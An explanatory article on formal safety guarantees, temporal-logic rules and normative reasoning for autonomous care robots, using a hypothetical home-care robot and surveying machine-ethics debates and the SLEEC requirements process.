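# Formal safety guarantees and normative reasoning for increasingly autonomous robots

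## What it means to guarantee a robot's behaviour and to give it norms

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a robot, as its designers have modelled it, will never do a specified dangerous thing. Normative reasoning is how a robot works out what it must, may or must not do in its current situation and chooses an action accordingly. Formal guarantees come from computer science and control engineering, while normative reasoning draws on logic and moral philosophy. Both apply to robots that work near people without someone approving each move.

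### Robot autonomy

The draft robotics vocabulary from ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines autonomy as the ability "to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". Read broadly, this definition includes a modern dishwasher. Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, distinguishes systems more finely by who makes the decisions and when. An automatic system follows a prescribed routine whose options its designers have generally fixed in advance. An adaptive system adjusts its performance in response to feedback, as cruise control does. An autonomous system makes decisions based on its beliefs about its situation at that moment. A "belief" here is information that the program stores, and it may be false.

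Robot autonomy is the range of decisions a robot makes and carries out without a person approving them. It is better to list those decisions than to assign the robot an autonomy level. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, notes that many scales of autonomy levels exist, that none is universally accepted, and that levels written for one setting may not apply in another. Taking orders does not make a robot less autonomous in this sense. The review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* counts a robot that a person has told to fetch food as fully autonomous if it handles every action involved by itself.

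An arm that welds car doors behind a fence has very little autonomy on this measure, however fast and strong it is. A programmer writes the instructions for its movements, called the task program, and runs them to confirm the path before production begins. ISO calls this run "program verification", but it is not a mathematical proof. In production, the arm repeats the movements people have already seen. The fence keeps everyone out of reach, and opening the gate stops the machine. Because the arm doesn't choose what to do, an engineer can argue that the whole installation is safe without analysing any decision-making.

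A hypothetical wheeled robot with one arm works in the flat of an older woman who lives alone with some help. In ISO's terms it is a service robot and a mobile manipulator, which means an arm on a moving platform. Its parts are ordinary. A laser scanner low on the base measures the distance to walls, furniture and people's legs. A depth camera on a short mast records the distance to each point in its picture and is used to find cups, door handles and people. Encoders track how far the wheels and joints have turned, a sensor in the wrist measures force, and a microphone picks up requests. The arm ends in a two-fingered gripper.

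The robot fetches objects, hands over drinks and opens the curtains. The resident walks with a frame, and her hands shake. A care worker comes every morning and evening, a daughter visits with a small child, and occasionally a plumber comes whom the robot has never encountered. None of them is a trained operator. When the resident asks for tea, she sets only the goal, and the robot decides which route to take, how to grip the cup and when to let go.

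*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes a real robot similar to the care-flat robot. The Care-O-bot is an assistant in a house at the University of Hertfordshire, where sensors report on the rooms and their occupants. Groups of high-level rules combine its movements, speech and lights into behaviours, and researchers have formally checked properties of this decision-making. Users can also compose new behaviours through an interface, so the designers of such a robot cannot review every behaviour before it is deployed.

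### The three parts of a formal guarantee

A formal guarantee is a proof that a stated property holds for every behaviour a model allows, given stated assumptions. Seshia and Sadigh (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure. A verification program takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property, and answers yes or no. One can write a "yes" as

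$$E, M \models P,$$

which reads: in environment $E$, the model $M$ satisfies the property $P$. As *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains, engineers specify $E$ to make explicit what they are assuming about the surroundings.

A small calculation for the care-flat robot shows the parts at work. Suppose the model is this: the base travels at no more than $v = 0.5$ metres per second, begins to brake within $\tau = 0.2$ seconds of the scanner detecting something, and slows at $b = 1$ metre per second squared. The property is that the moving base never reaches a stationary obstacle. The base needs

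$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, so a rule that triggers the brakes at 0.3 metres satisfies the property at every permitted speed. The assumptions are that the scanner detects the obstacle, that the obstacle stays put and that the tyres grip. Spill a drink on the floor, halve the braking, and the base needs 0.35 metres. The algebra is as sound as before, but it describes a different floor.

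Testing would have sampled some of the robot's runs. The proof covers all of them, including combinations of speed and distance that no tester thought to try, and this is its whole attraction. The price is that somebody has to write the assumptions down, and some of them look too obvious to mention. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) deals with supervisors, high-level programs that decide which of a robot's capabilities to activate, and which an algorithm generates from a specification. One of its assumptions is

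$$G\left(\pi_a \to X \bigvee_{o \in O(\pi)} o\right).$$

Here $G$ means "always", $X$ means "at the next step", $\pi_a$ means that the capability $\pi$ is active, and $O(\pi)$ is the list of outcomes the designers have declared for it. In words, an active capability always returns one of its declared outcomes at the next step. Two other conditions ensure that a capability never returns two outcomes at once and that inactive capabilities return none. Suppose the capability is "grasp the cup" and its declared outcomes are "held" and "missed". If the cup tips and wedges against the gripper, and the controller reports neither outcome, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

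A robot can also be dangerous despite a valid proof if its designers proved the wrong thing. Luckcuck separates verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that the system serves its intended purpose. For example, a proof that a robot avoids collisions does not show that it will avoid scalding someone. Luckcuck also describes a "reality gap", meaning that the surroundings designers model beforehand never quite match the ones the robot meets. Models are still useful despite this gap. Luckcuck cites a study in which Sotiropoulos and colleagues took 33 bugs from a robot's field test and reproduced all but one in a crude simulation. However, the study concerned simulation, and reproducing a bug in a simulator does not show that designers can find a hazard that nobody modelled.

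*Safe-ROS* (2025) shows how narrow an accurately stated guarantee can be. It adds a separate safety function to a robot in a nuclear inspection scenario, which monitors the main controller and intervenes. The paper verifies a single requirement, that the robot stops when it is too close to an obstacle. The proof covers only the safety function, not the whole robot, and it does not establish that the sensor readings are valid or that the robot's messages are correctly translated into the terms of the proof. Even if the robot stops exactly as required, stopping may be the wrong response, since it can come to rest in a hazardous place. In the care flat, it could block the bathroom door with the resident inside.

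*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) offers a partial solution to the problem of uncertain environments. Designers can prove ordinary software correct for a fixed, known machine, but they know a robot's surroundings only in part, so they may do better to prove that the robot acts correctly given what it knows. For example, instead of proving that the arm never touches the child, they would prove that it never moves while the robot believes the child is within reach. This claim is weaker but far easier to establish, and how well it protects the child depends on how accurate the robot's beliefs are.

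### Norms and the agents that use them

The care-flat robot could satisfy every collision property and still open the curtains on a resident who is getting dressed. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, say that safe behaviour is essential but not sufficient, because other things are also at stake, including free will, privacy and dignity, particularly in homes and healthcare.

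A norm is a rule about what the robot must, may or must not do in given circumstances, such as "do what the resident asks" or "do not expose her to view while she dresses". Each of these is easy to follow alone, but they conflict if she asks the robot to open the curtains while she is half dressed. Normative reasoning means recognising that both norms apply, resolving the conflict, and choosing an action accordingly, such as asking whether she would like to wait a minute.

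Not every well-behaved machine reasons in this way. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. Ethical impact agents, the weakest kind, only have good or bad effects, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents, such as a cash machine that hands out the right amount, have ethical considerations built into their design and respond automatically to fixed situations. Explicit ethical agents interpret general principles to fit the case and resolve conflicts between them. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the prime example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thought that full agents were too ambitious a goal for engineers, at least for now, and that implicit agents were not ambitious enough.

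A hard limit on speed near people makes the care-flat robot an implicit ethical agent, but it would be an explicit one if it weighed the resident's request against her privacy. Moor concedes that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A fixed response with enough exceptions starts to look like a principle. The distinction is still useful to engineers. The designers know the reason for the speed limit and may have documented it, but the robot's program does not contain it. An explicit agent's program contains the norm itself, so people can read it, change it and check how it interacts with other norms.

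### Where the checks sit in the controller

Most robot controllers fit a three-layer model, which Bremner and colleagues illustrate with a robot that fetches a beer. The top layer sets the goal of retrieving the beer from the fridge. The middle layer breaks the goal into tasks, such as moving to the fridge and opening its door. The bottom layer turns each task into motor actions, such as rolling forward or raising the arm. For the care-flat robot, the goal might be to bring tea, one task might be to hand over the cup, and the motor actions might be a stream of wheel speeds and joint movements.

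An ethical layer is a separate part of the controller that compares possible actions against norms before the robot carries one out. Bremner and colleagues place theirs between tasks and motor actions, where it simulates the likely outcome of each candidate task and passes on the one that best fits the norms. Such a layer could replace "hand over the cup" with "put the cup on the table beside her" because of the resident's tremor. Bremner and colleagues chose this position because it suited their code of ethics, and they acknowledge that the right position depends on which layer's output the norms can be applied to.

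A safety filter operates at a lower level, between the motor commands and the motors. The robot must always stay within a safe set of states, such as all combinations of speed and distance from which the base can still stop in time. If a command would take the robot out of that set, the filter changes the command, perhaps by slowing the wheels. It has to check every command, whereas the ethical layer in Bremner and colleagues' experiments reconsidered its choice about once a second.

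Neither component can do the other's job. A filter that uses only distances and speeds cannot represent that the tea is hot, and an ethical layer that compares whole tasks is too coarse to detect a wheel turning slightly too fast. Keeping them separate also makes each one small enough to verify independently of the rest of the controller. Even if no one can analyse a large neural network higher up, designers can still prove some properties of the component that has final control over its output.

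### Why less supervision calls for both

The case for combining guarantees with normative reasoning runs as follows.

1. A person who approves a robot's actions stops some of the bad ones.
2. The more autonomy the robot has, the fewer of its actions a person approves.
3. So designers who do not want more harm must rule out more of the bad actions in advance.
4. They cannot foresee every situation, so they must leave some choices to the robot.
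5. Nobody reviews those choices as the robot makes them, so the robot should make them on grounds that people can inspect.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. A person who steers a robot by remote control attends to it the whole time. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* gives the contrasting example of a delivery robot that gets its orders at intervals and works without oversight in between.

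The third step does not necessarily require proof, because designers can also test the robot or give it less to do. For example, a robot that carries only cold water does not need a proof that it will not scald anyone. Proof is worthwhile where a failure would be grave and there are too many possible situations to sample. Even then it is not yet routine, and Farrell and colleagues describe the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved issue.

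A robot should often stop and call for help when it meets something its designers did not foresee, but this does not fully answer the fourth step. The robot first has to recognise that the situation is new. Stopping is also a choice with consequences, for example when the gripper is holding a hot cup above someone's lap. And if the robot calls for help often enough, people have to supervise it again, as they did before it was autonomous.

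The fifth step is the most important. Fisher compares an aircraft's autopilot, which holds a course and a height, with the human pilot, who decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. He argues that once a program takes over the pilot's decisions, we have to assess why it makes its choices as well as what it does, and that we can, at least in principle, inspect its reasoning. Bremner and colleagues argue that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to prove that a robot's every action will turn out well, but that designers can prove the robot chose each action for good reasons. This lets designers check the rules of choice before deployment and investigators read a record of the reasoning afterwards. But the guarantee is limited, because a robot with a false belief or a badly written norm can have a clear reason for doing harm. The reasons can also be read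 only if the robot decides by explicit rules. Luckcuck notes that neural networks are much harder to inspect, and recommends explicit, logic-based methods for the high-level decisions of safety-critical systems.

Bremner and colleagues also predict that people will expect a better capacity for moral judgement from robots as the robots' cognitive, perceptual and motor abilities expand. The studies they cite found that the moral standards people apply to robots depend on the robots' appearance, which is not quite the same as their abilities. A better reason to believe the prediction is that a more capable robot faces more situations that call for judgement. For example, a robot with no arm cannot be at fault for handing a hot drink to a child, and a robot that cannot tell a child from an adult cannot follow a rule about children.

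None of this settles which decisions a robot should make, and whether robots should reason about norms at all remains in dispute. Competence at a decision is not enough to justify giving it to a robot. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor imagines a robot capable of choosing a woman's next meal, and observes that she would probably, and justifiably, prefer to choose it herself.

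## Setting requirements from what the robot can decide, sense and handle

The designers of the care-flat robot need a list of what it can do before they can decide what to prove about it or which norms to give it. Those norms may in turn call for an ability the robot lacks. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) bases its method for writing requirements on both of these links. A camera that lets a care robot recognise residents or notice a fall makes privacy norms relevant. If the robot can tell that a patient is unwell, a duty of care means it should also have a way to alert staff.

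### Three axes of ability

A useful profile records which decisions the robot makes without a person's approval, what it can perceive, and what it can hold or move. These are separate axes because a robot can be advanced on one and have no ability on another, like a welding arm that handles heavy loads but makes no decisions.

When a care worker approves a handover, she also checks, probably without noticing, that the cup isn't too full and that the child isn't underfoot. If the robot takes over the decision, its designers have to find out what she was checking. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where eight contributors give often conflicting answers, Fabio Fossa suggests that automating a task creates a need for a moral machine only if the task calls for moral agency when people do it. If it does, automating the task hands over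 the moral part too. Carrying a folded towel to the bathroom calls for little if any moral agency, but opening the curtains does call for it, since a person would check whether the resident was dressed.

Perception determines which rules the robot can apply. Until it can tell a child from an adult, its designers have to set each limit for the most fragile person who might be there. Once it can recognise a child, it can follow the rule "keep hot drinks out of a child's reach", but it can also break it, so the designers must now say how often the recognition may fail and what the robot should do when it is unsure. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, argues that "ought" requires "able", and on that ground excludes Asimov's laws of robotics, which she considers computationally and logically intractable. Engineers cannot require what the robot is unable to do, but they chose its abilities,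 so they may also have to defend leaving one out.

Giving a robot an arm calls for requirements such as limits on its speed, its force and the objects it may carry near people. Designers must also consider harm through inaction. A robot without an arm can only sound an alarm when it detects a smoking pan. If the robot has an arm that can reach the hob and turn the knob, leaving the knob alone becomes a choice, and the designers need to decide when that choice is acceptable. Alan Winfield, another contributor to the 2019 paper, imagines a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. The passer-by has kept her safe, but he has also acted morally, because he anticipated what her inattention would lead to and prevented it. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson go further in the same paper, arguing that a robot looking after a young child might be right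 to push him over to keep him from running in front of a car.

The care-flat robot should probably never push anyone, since a resident who walks with a frame could break a hip, but this question only arose once the robot had an arm. Some rules also depend on a combination of abilities. A rule against handing hot tea to a child involves all three axes, because it applies to a robot that can carry the tea, choose when to hand it over, and recognise both the child and the heat.

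### When the cases outgrow any list

One way to set requirements would be to list every situation and decide each one. Suppose the flat contains 200 kinds of object, the robot has ten actions, such as carrying, pouring and handing over, and the designers distinguish five contexts: the resident alone, the resident asleep, the care worker present, the child visiting and a stranger in the flat. That gives

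$$200 \times 10 \times 5 = 10{,}000 \text{ cases.}$$

A reviewer who spent a minute on each case would need about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, which is tedious but possible. However, many hazards depend on two objects at once. Bleach, for example, is safe enough in its own bottle but dangerous in a drinking glass. Since 200 objects form 19,900 pairs, the list grows to 995,000 cases, which would take the same reviewer about eight years.

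Designers can shorten the list by restricting the robot, as *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) recommends. The paper's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its makers may not know which move it will play next, but this creates no moral problem because the program can only place stones on a board. In the flat, a robot that handles only 20 kinds of object has 190 pairs and therefore 9,500 paired cases, which brings the review back to about four weeks. However, such a robot can fetch very little, and its designers still can't control who comes to the door.

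The alternative is to write rules about categories. "Never hand a hot drink to a child" replaces many entries, including those for cups the family hasn't bought yet. But the robot must now sort cups and people into the right categories, and the rules will have exceptions. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) judge explicit, logic-based rules best suited to limited domains where designers can predict the context of each decision. A flat is a limited domain, but less limited than a game board. Calinescu and colleagues recall Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they consider it an open question when a set of rules is sufficient.

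### When more ability allows a looser limit

Not every new ability adds to the requirements. Better sensing can justify smaller margins. The base of the care-flat robot needs 0.225 metres to stop from full speed, and if its scanner can misplace an obstacle by up to $e$ metres, the brakes have to come on at a measured distance of at least

$$0.225 + e.$$

With an error of 0.15 metres that is 0.375 metres, and with an error of 0.03 metres it is 0.255 metres. This difference can determine whether the robot is useful in a small flat. Suppose the base is 0.6 metres wide and a doorway is 0.8 metres wide. Driving through the middle leaves 0.1 metres on each side, so a robot that may misjudge its sideways position by 0.15 metres is not guaranteed to miss the frame, while one that misjudges it by at most 0.03 metres is.

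The speed limit also depends on what the robot can recognise. A robot that cannot recognise children has to move at a child-safe speed around everyone. If it could recognise them, it might move faster around the care worker and finish its errands sooner, but the guarantee would then have a smaller margin and depend on the recognition being right. This is worthwhile only if the designers can support that assumption with evidence and the robot returns to the slower limit whenever recognition is uncertain.

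### Four robots compared

Charisi and colleagues observe that earlier intelligent machines, from industrial robots to programmed household appliances, either worked in a segregated space or could not damage their surroundings. The table compares one robot that still works in a segregated space with three that do not. The last is a general-purpose humanoid controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into robot commands.

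| Robot | Decides alone | Perceives | Handles | Guarantees it needs | Norms it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced welding arm | Nothing beyond its task program | Its own joint positions and the state of the gate | Car doors, a welding tool | Opening the gate stops the arm, and the arm cannot reach past the fence | None in its program, since people settle who may enter and when |
| Wheeled obstacle-avoider | Route and speed | Distances to obstacles | A fixed load | The moving base never reaches an obstacle, given stated sensing and braking | A few built-in ones, such as giving way and keeping exits clear |
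| Care-flat robot | Route, grip, moment of handover, when to ask or call for help | People, objects, spoken requests, force at the wrist | Drinks, curtains, household objects | The same for the base, plus limits on arm speed and contact force, and a safe response when the controller fails with a cup in the gripper | Privacy, consent, hot drinks and children, when to summon help, when to question a request |
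| Humanoid run by a VLA model | How to carry out almost any spoken instruction | Much of what a camera can show, with errors that are hard to predict | Tools, appliances, doors, possibly people | Limits on speed, force and reach enforced outside the network, a fallback, and a way to stop without falling over | All of these, plus grounds for refusing an instruction and a way to act when no rule applies |

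Further down the table, the number of norms grows faster than the number of guarantees. Many of the guarantees limit the robot's joints, speeds and forces, which are finite in number whatever the robot is doing. The norms depend on what the objects are and who is present, and these vary with every task. The humanoid also can't stop as safely as the other robots. A wheeled base can usually stop and stay upright, but a humanoid that cuts its motors may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

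### The SLEEC process

Calinescu and colleagues propose five stages for turning social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms into requirements that engineers can check. Developers list the agent's capabilities, elicit rules from its stakeholders, check the rules for conflicts and gaps, build them into the agent, and verify that the agent complies. The running example is ALMI, a prototype quite like the care-flat robot. ALMI has an arm on a wheeled base and helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home.

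Capability specification begins with the robot's mission. The ALMI team worked with prospective users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center in Barcelona and chose two uses: helping someone cook a simple pasta dish, and calling for emergency support if the robot found the user on the floor or if there was a fire. These uses require the robot to fetch ingredients, detect a person on the floor and place a call. Other capabilities came from norms. The principles of beneficence and autonomy led researchers to add a timer that signals mealtimes, a check on whether the user is busy with something the robot shouldn't interrupt, and a way to postpone the reminder. For falls, they added a check on whether the user assents to a call. This stage produces an informal list of capabilities, with use cases that non-engineers can follow.

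In the elicitation stage, a group that may include ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users picks the principles that matter for the robot and turns them into rules. For each principle, the group finds a concrete proxy and links it to one of the robot's capabilities. Then it writes a rule in the form "when ... then ... unless ...". For example, the group might choose assent as the proxy for autonomy and link it to the robot's voice recognition. Under the resulting rule, the robot must call for emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless that person does not assent.

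This rule shows that the proxy is the weak point. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for help for the person who most needed it. Calinescu and colleagues use this fault to illustrate what a formal check of the rules can reveal, and they repair it by limiting the exception to responsive people. But the robot could not tell whether someone was responsive, so the repair requires a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

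Rules therefore send the designers back to the list of abilities, and the new abilities may make further norms relevant. Let $C$ be the current set of abilities, $R(C)$ the abilities that the applicable norms require, and $F(C)$ the abilities that they forbid. The designers can stop when

$$R(C) \subseteq C \quad \text{and} \quad F(C) \cap C = \varnothing,$$

that is, when the robot has everything its norms require and nothing they forbid. If designers only ever added abilities from a finite catalogue, the process would have to end, either with a stable set or with a norm that calls for something nobody can supply. But they may also have to remove abilities, and then the process can go round in circles. Suppose that a duty of care requires the care-flat robot to detect falls in the bathroom, and that its only means of doing so is the depth camera. Privacy forbids a camera in the bathroom.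 Take the camera out and the duty of care is unmet, put it back and the privacy norm is broken. A pendant that the resident presses might end the cycle, if she remembers to wear it.

Calinescu and colleagues conclude that if capabilities and rules never reach a stable combination, developing a compliant agent is infeasible, and stopping the project is then valid and necessary. They would also cancel a project if the people involved could not agree on the requirements, a needed capability cost too much, or the robot was no longer useful once its designers had removed the troublesome capabilities. Infeasibility here is a judgement rather than a proven result, because a different group might choose other proxies and reach a stable set, and the process does not specify how many rounds are enough. Calinescu and colleagues call for formal stopping criteria for negotiations over conflicting values.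 They also warn that participants without technical training often propose requirements that no one can build, while engineers overlook the subtleties of the norms.

### Who should weigh the norms

Even a stable set of rules leaves conflicts to settle. The designer can settle them in advance and program the answers into the robot, a person on call can settle them when the robot asks, or the robot can settle them itself as they arise. People in machine ethics, the study of how to give machines ethical reasoning, use the term "artificial moral agent" for a robot that settles these conflicts itself.

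Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach made the case for such agents in several works with co-authors. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote a passage by Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit, who expected that as systems grew more sophisticated and worked autonomously in more environments, it would become more important for them to have "'ethical subroutines' of their own". Alejandro Rosas explains in the 2019 paper why the range of situations a robot meets should matter. An implicit ethical agent such as a cash machine can manage with rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x" as long as the relevant facts are few. A robot that moves freely and learns about every part of life would meet combinations of facts for which nobody had written a rule, and it would then need the moral principles behind such rules. Rosas thinks present healthcare robots can still do without moral reasoning, except perhaps where a robot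 has to make a patient feel cared for.

Another argument comes from Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically*, which points out that people predict one another's behaviour partly by inferring mental states and partly by knowing their community's norms, and makes a case for robots that can do both. The care-flat robot would benefit. If it knows that people usually close the door to undress, it can guess why the resident has closed hers. But this only supports giving the robot knowledge of norms, which it could use to predict people while leaving every hard choice to someone else.

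Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want designers to make robots safe, not to give them moral reasoning. They point out that designers have always dealt with dangerous technology by adding safety features, such as sensors on lift doors and guards on lawnmowers, or by limiting where people use it, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but its trainers only make it safe and reliable. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, deals with life and death, but the human operator makes the decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, though not on research.

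This position is strong because it rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want machines to reason morally. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist who works on robots' moral competence, had claimed that building morally competent robots was the only way to minimise human harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that nearly everything can harm someone, particularly if harm includes the misuse of personal data, so the same reasoning would require even kettles to be morally competent. They are surely right that a risk of harm isn't enough to justify moral reasoning in a machine.

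Their position is weaker where a robot can do wrong without being unsafe. Fossa imagines a future patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, but whose robot carer goes on feeding her, carefully and without hurting her. No safety feature would stop the robot, even though its behavior is badly wrong. The Corti example doesn't help, because Corti only advises. As Fossa points out, the comparison would hold only if engineers automated the whole emergency service, including the operators. Ben Byford adds that a robot with only safety features may do nothing in a situation its programmers did not foresee.

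Bryson's objection is that people are responsible for the robots they create, because they have complete control over when and how they create them. If they held a robot responsible for what they designed it to do, they would be disowning their own design. Nor are they excused when effects emerge unexpectedly from a complex system. An owner whose dog or car kills a child is not guilty of murder but can be guilty of negligence or manslaughter, and Bryson asks why a robot should be different.

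Bryson and the Andersons agree on more than the dispute suggests. Bryson accepts that people can program machines to recognise more and less socially acceptable actions and use that information to choose what to do. She opposes machines that choose the worse action of their own volition and so take the blame. The Andersons agree with her about blame. They want robots to act on ethical principles but do not regard robots as full ethical agents, and they hold the people who design and build the robots responsible for bad behaviour. So the care-flat robot can reason about norms, in the sense used here, without anyone having to blame it.

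Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise another objection that is harder to answer. An elderly man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the robot brings it, it may contribute to his poor health, and if it refuses, it restricts his freedom. They argue that nobody should put a robot in charge of such decisions until it is clear what distinguishes a good robot from a bad one, and there is no agreed moral theory that settles this. The example shows that a robot should not decide on its own to overrule a competent adult for his own good. But the designer cannot avoid the issue by declining to build a moral agent, because the robot will either bring the wine or not. The designer can only choose who decides, and in this case the obvious candidate is the man himself.

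A human on call is attractive for similar reasons, since the person can know things about the family that no rule contains, but they may not respond in time. Byford and Fossa both note that people cannot react fast enough to take over from a self-driving car. In the flat, a care worker who answers in 30 seconds can decide whether to let the plumber into the bedroom, but she cannot stop a cup that is already tipping. Erica Neely adds that having a human intervene in every interaction would be impractical, and perhaps undesirable, for machines with a broad range of tasks.

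Adam Poulsen proposes ranking the designer's safety limits above the robot's ethical decisions, so that the robot makes those decisions only within the limits. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that respects an impatient user's independence by letting her take the controls, but locks her out when she is about to hit something. This ranking is a sensible default for a care robot, but it conflicts with the Andersons' example of pushing a child out of the path of a car, because a strict rule against hurting anyone would forbid the push. If safety limits always take priority, designers should set them where nothing could justify crossing them, not merely where crossing them is usually bad.

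Winfield builds ethical robots in the laboratory but is sceptical about using them. He wrote in 2019 that a moratorium on sales was premature because the only explicit ethical agents were a few minimal prototypes. He thought any real product would need public consultation and stricter oversight than an ordinary robot.

### What people expect of robots

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, report the first comparison of people's moral judgements about humans and robots. Across two online experiments, 316 participants considered a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can save several people from a runaway vehicle by an action that kills one. The decision-maker was either a human or a robot, and participants judged whether the action was permissible, whether the decision was wrong and how much blame the decision-maker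 deserved.

Participants expected the robot, more strongly than the human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and they blamed the robot more than the human when it did not. They generally thought it permissible for a human to make the sacrifice, but blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing.

If this result carries over to homes, doing nothing is not a neutral default for a robot. A resident's family may think a robot that freezes has done wrong, even though designers tend to assume it hasn't. But when a robot has to choose between two rescues, who deserves help can matter more to people than the number saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 participants on a rescue dilemma in which doing nothing was not an option. In the first, people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing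 two people who had caused it. A web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern.

Participants in both sets of experiments responded to imagined emergencies rather than everyday matters such as tea and curtains. Poulsen's own research is closer to the care flat. He reports a study with 102 participants in which a care robot designed to respect an individual user's values proved acceptable and usable, but he was evaluating his own approach. Winfield notes that without field trials nobody knows whether ethical reasoning makes the public trust robots more. He expects trust to come from consistent behaviour and from a robot that can answer questions like "what would you do if I fell down?" That suggests a requirement designers can meet, since a robot with an explicit rule about falls can state it.

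Expectations are also only part of the evidence for a requirement. Bryson insists that "is" does not imply "ought", and that intuitions about robots are an unreliable guide because sellers can exploit them. Designers can use a survey to learn what the family will blame them for, but not whether that blame is justified.

### Assigning each requirement

The designers can sort their requirements by asking the following questions in order and stopping at the first "yes".

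1. Can they state the danger in quantities that the robot measures, with a threshold that no good reason would justify crossing? If so, it should be a proved limit.
2. Can the people affected agree beforehand on what the robot should do, exceptions included, in terms that the robot can recognise? If so, it should be an explicit rule.
3. Is there time to ask someone entitled to decide, and can the robot wait safely for the answer? If so, a human should decide.
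4. Is there evidence that the robot will choose better than it would by simply stopping? If so, it may use its own judgement among the actions that the limits and rules leave open, and it should keep a record of its reasons.

A ban on touching people fails the first question because the robot might need to steady the resident, but a cap on contact force below the level that injures her passes. Keeping hot drinks away from the child also fails, since "hot drink" and "child" are categories rather than measured quantities, but the family can easily agree on a rule. The decision about the fourth glass of wine goes to a human because the daughter and the resident may never agree about it, the robot can wait, and the person entitled to decide has already answered by asking for the wine.

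Few decisions should reach the fourth question. One might arise if a child runs towards the robot while it is holding a full cup of tea over the resident's lap. The robot could lift the cup, put it down or hold still, and the best choice depends on where everyone is moving. People's judgement comes before the robot's in this order because people can know more about the situation and can be held responsible for the decision. The robot's advantage is mainly that it is already there and can act quickly.

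If all four answers are "no", the designers should remove the ability or the task. Suppose they want the robot to turn off the hob when a pan is smoking, but it can't reliably identify from its camera which knob controls which ring, and the resident would be too slow to help. An automatic cut-off switch on the cooker would do the job better, so the robot wouldn't need to operate the knobs.

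## Writing safety limits and norms as rules that can be checked

The norm "do not embarrass the resident" needs a concrete proxy before a program can test it. In the care flat, a reasonable proxy is that the robot never opens the curtains while the resident is undressed. This rule covers one action under one condition, which the robot can try to judge from its camera. The rule is much narrower than the original norm, since a robot that follows it could still announce the resident's medication in front of the plumber. That case needs a separate rule.

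Rules of this kind use a fixed vocabulary. Calinescu and colleagues divide it into events, which happen at an instant, such as a request or a smoke alarm, and measures, which the robot can read whenever it needs them, such as whether the resident is dressed. A trace describes one run of the robot as a list of moments, each with its time, the events that occurred and the value of every measure. A rule is checkable if a program can determine from any trace whether the robot kept it.

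### Temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about traces. Besides $G$ ("always"), it has the operator $F$, which means "at some moment from now on". With $\land$ for "and", $\neg$ for "not" and $\to$ for "if ... then", a safety limit for the care-flat robot reads

$$G\big((\text{holdingHotDrink} \land \text{childWithinReach}) \to \neg\,\text{openGripper}\big).$$

In words, whenever the robot is holding a hot drink and a child is within reach, the gripper stays closed. A deadline needs a time limit on $F$:

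$$G\big(\text{smokeAlarm} \to F_{[0,2]}\,\text{callSupport}\big).$$

A rule might require a robot to call for support within two minutes whenever the smoke alarm sounds. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) express such time limits using the operator $X$, which means "at the next step". If each step lasts one minute, $F_{[0,2]}\,p$ is short for $p \lor Xp \lor XXp$, which means that $p$ happens now, in one minute or in two. Without the time limit, a robot that had ignored the alarm for an hour would not yet have broken the rule, because it might still call.

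### The curtain rule

Most ethicists and care workers do not write formulas like these. The SLEEC language lets them write rules in near-English that a program can translate. Its best-known example is a rule that Beverley Townsend and colleagues wrote for a nursing-home robot. In outline:

> **When** the resident asks for the curtains to be opened, **then** the robot opens them,
> **unless** she is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and tells her why,
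> **unless** she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all.

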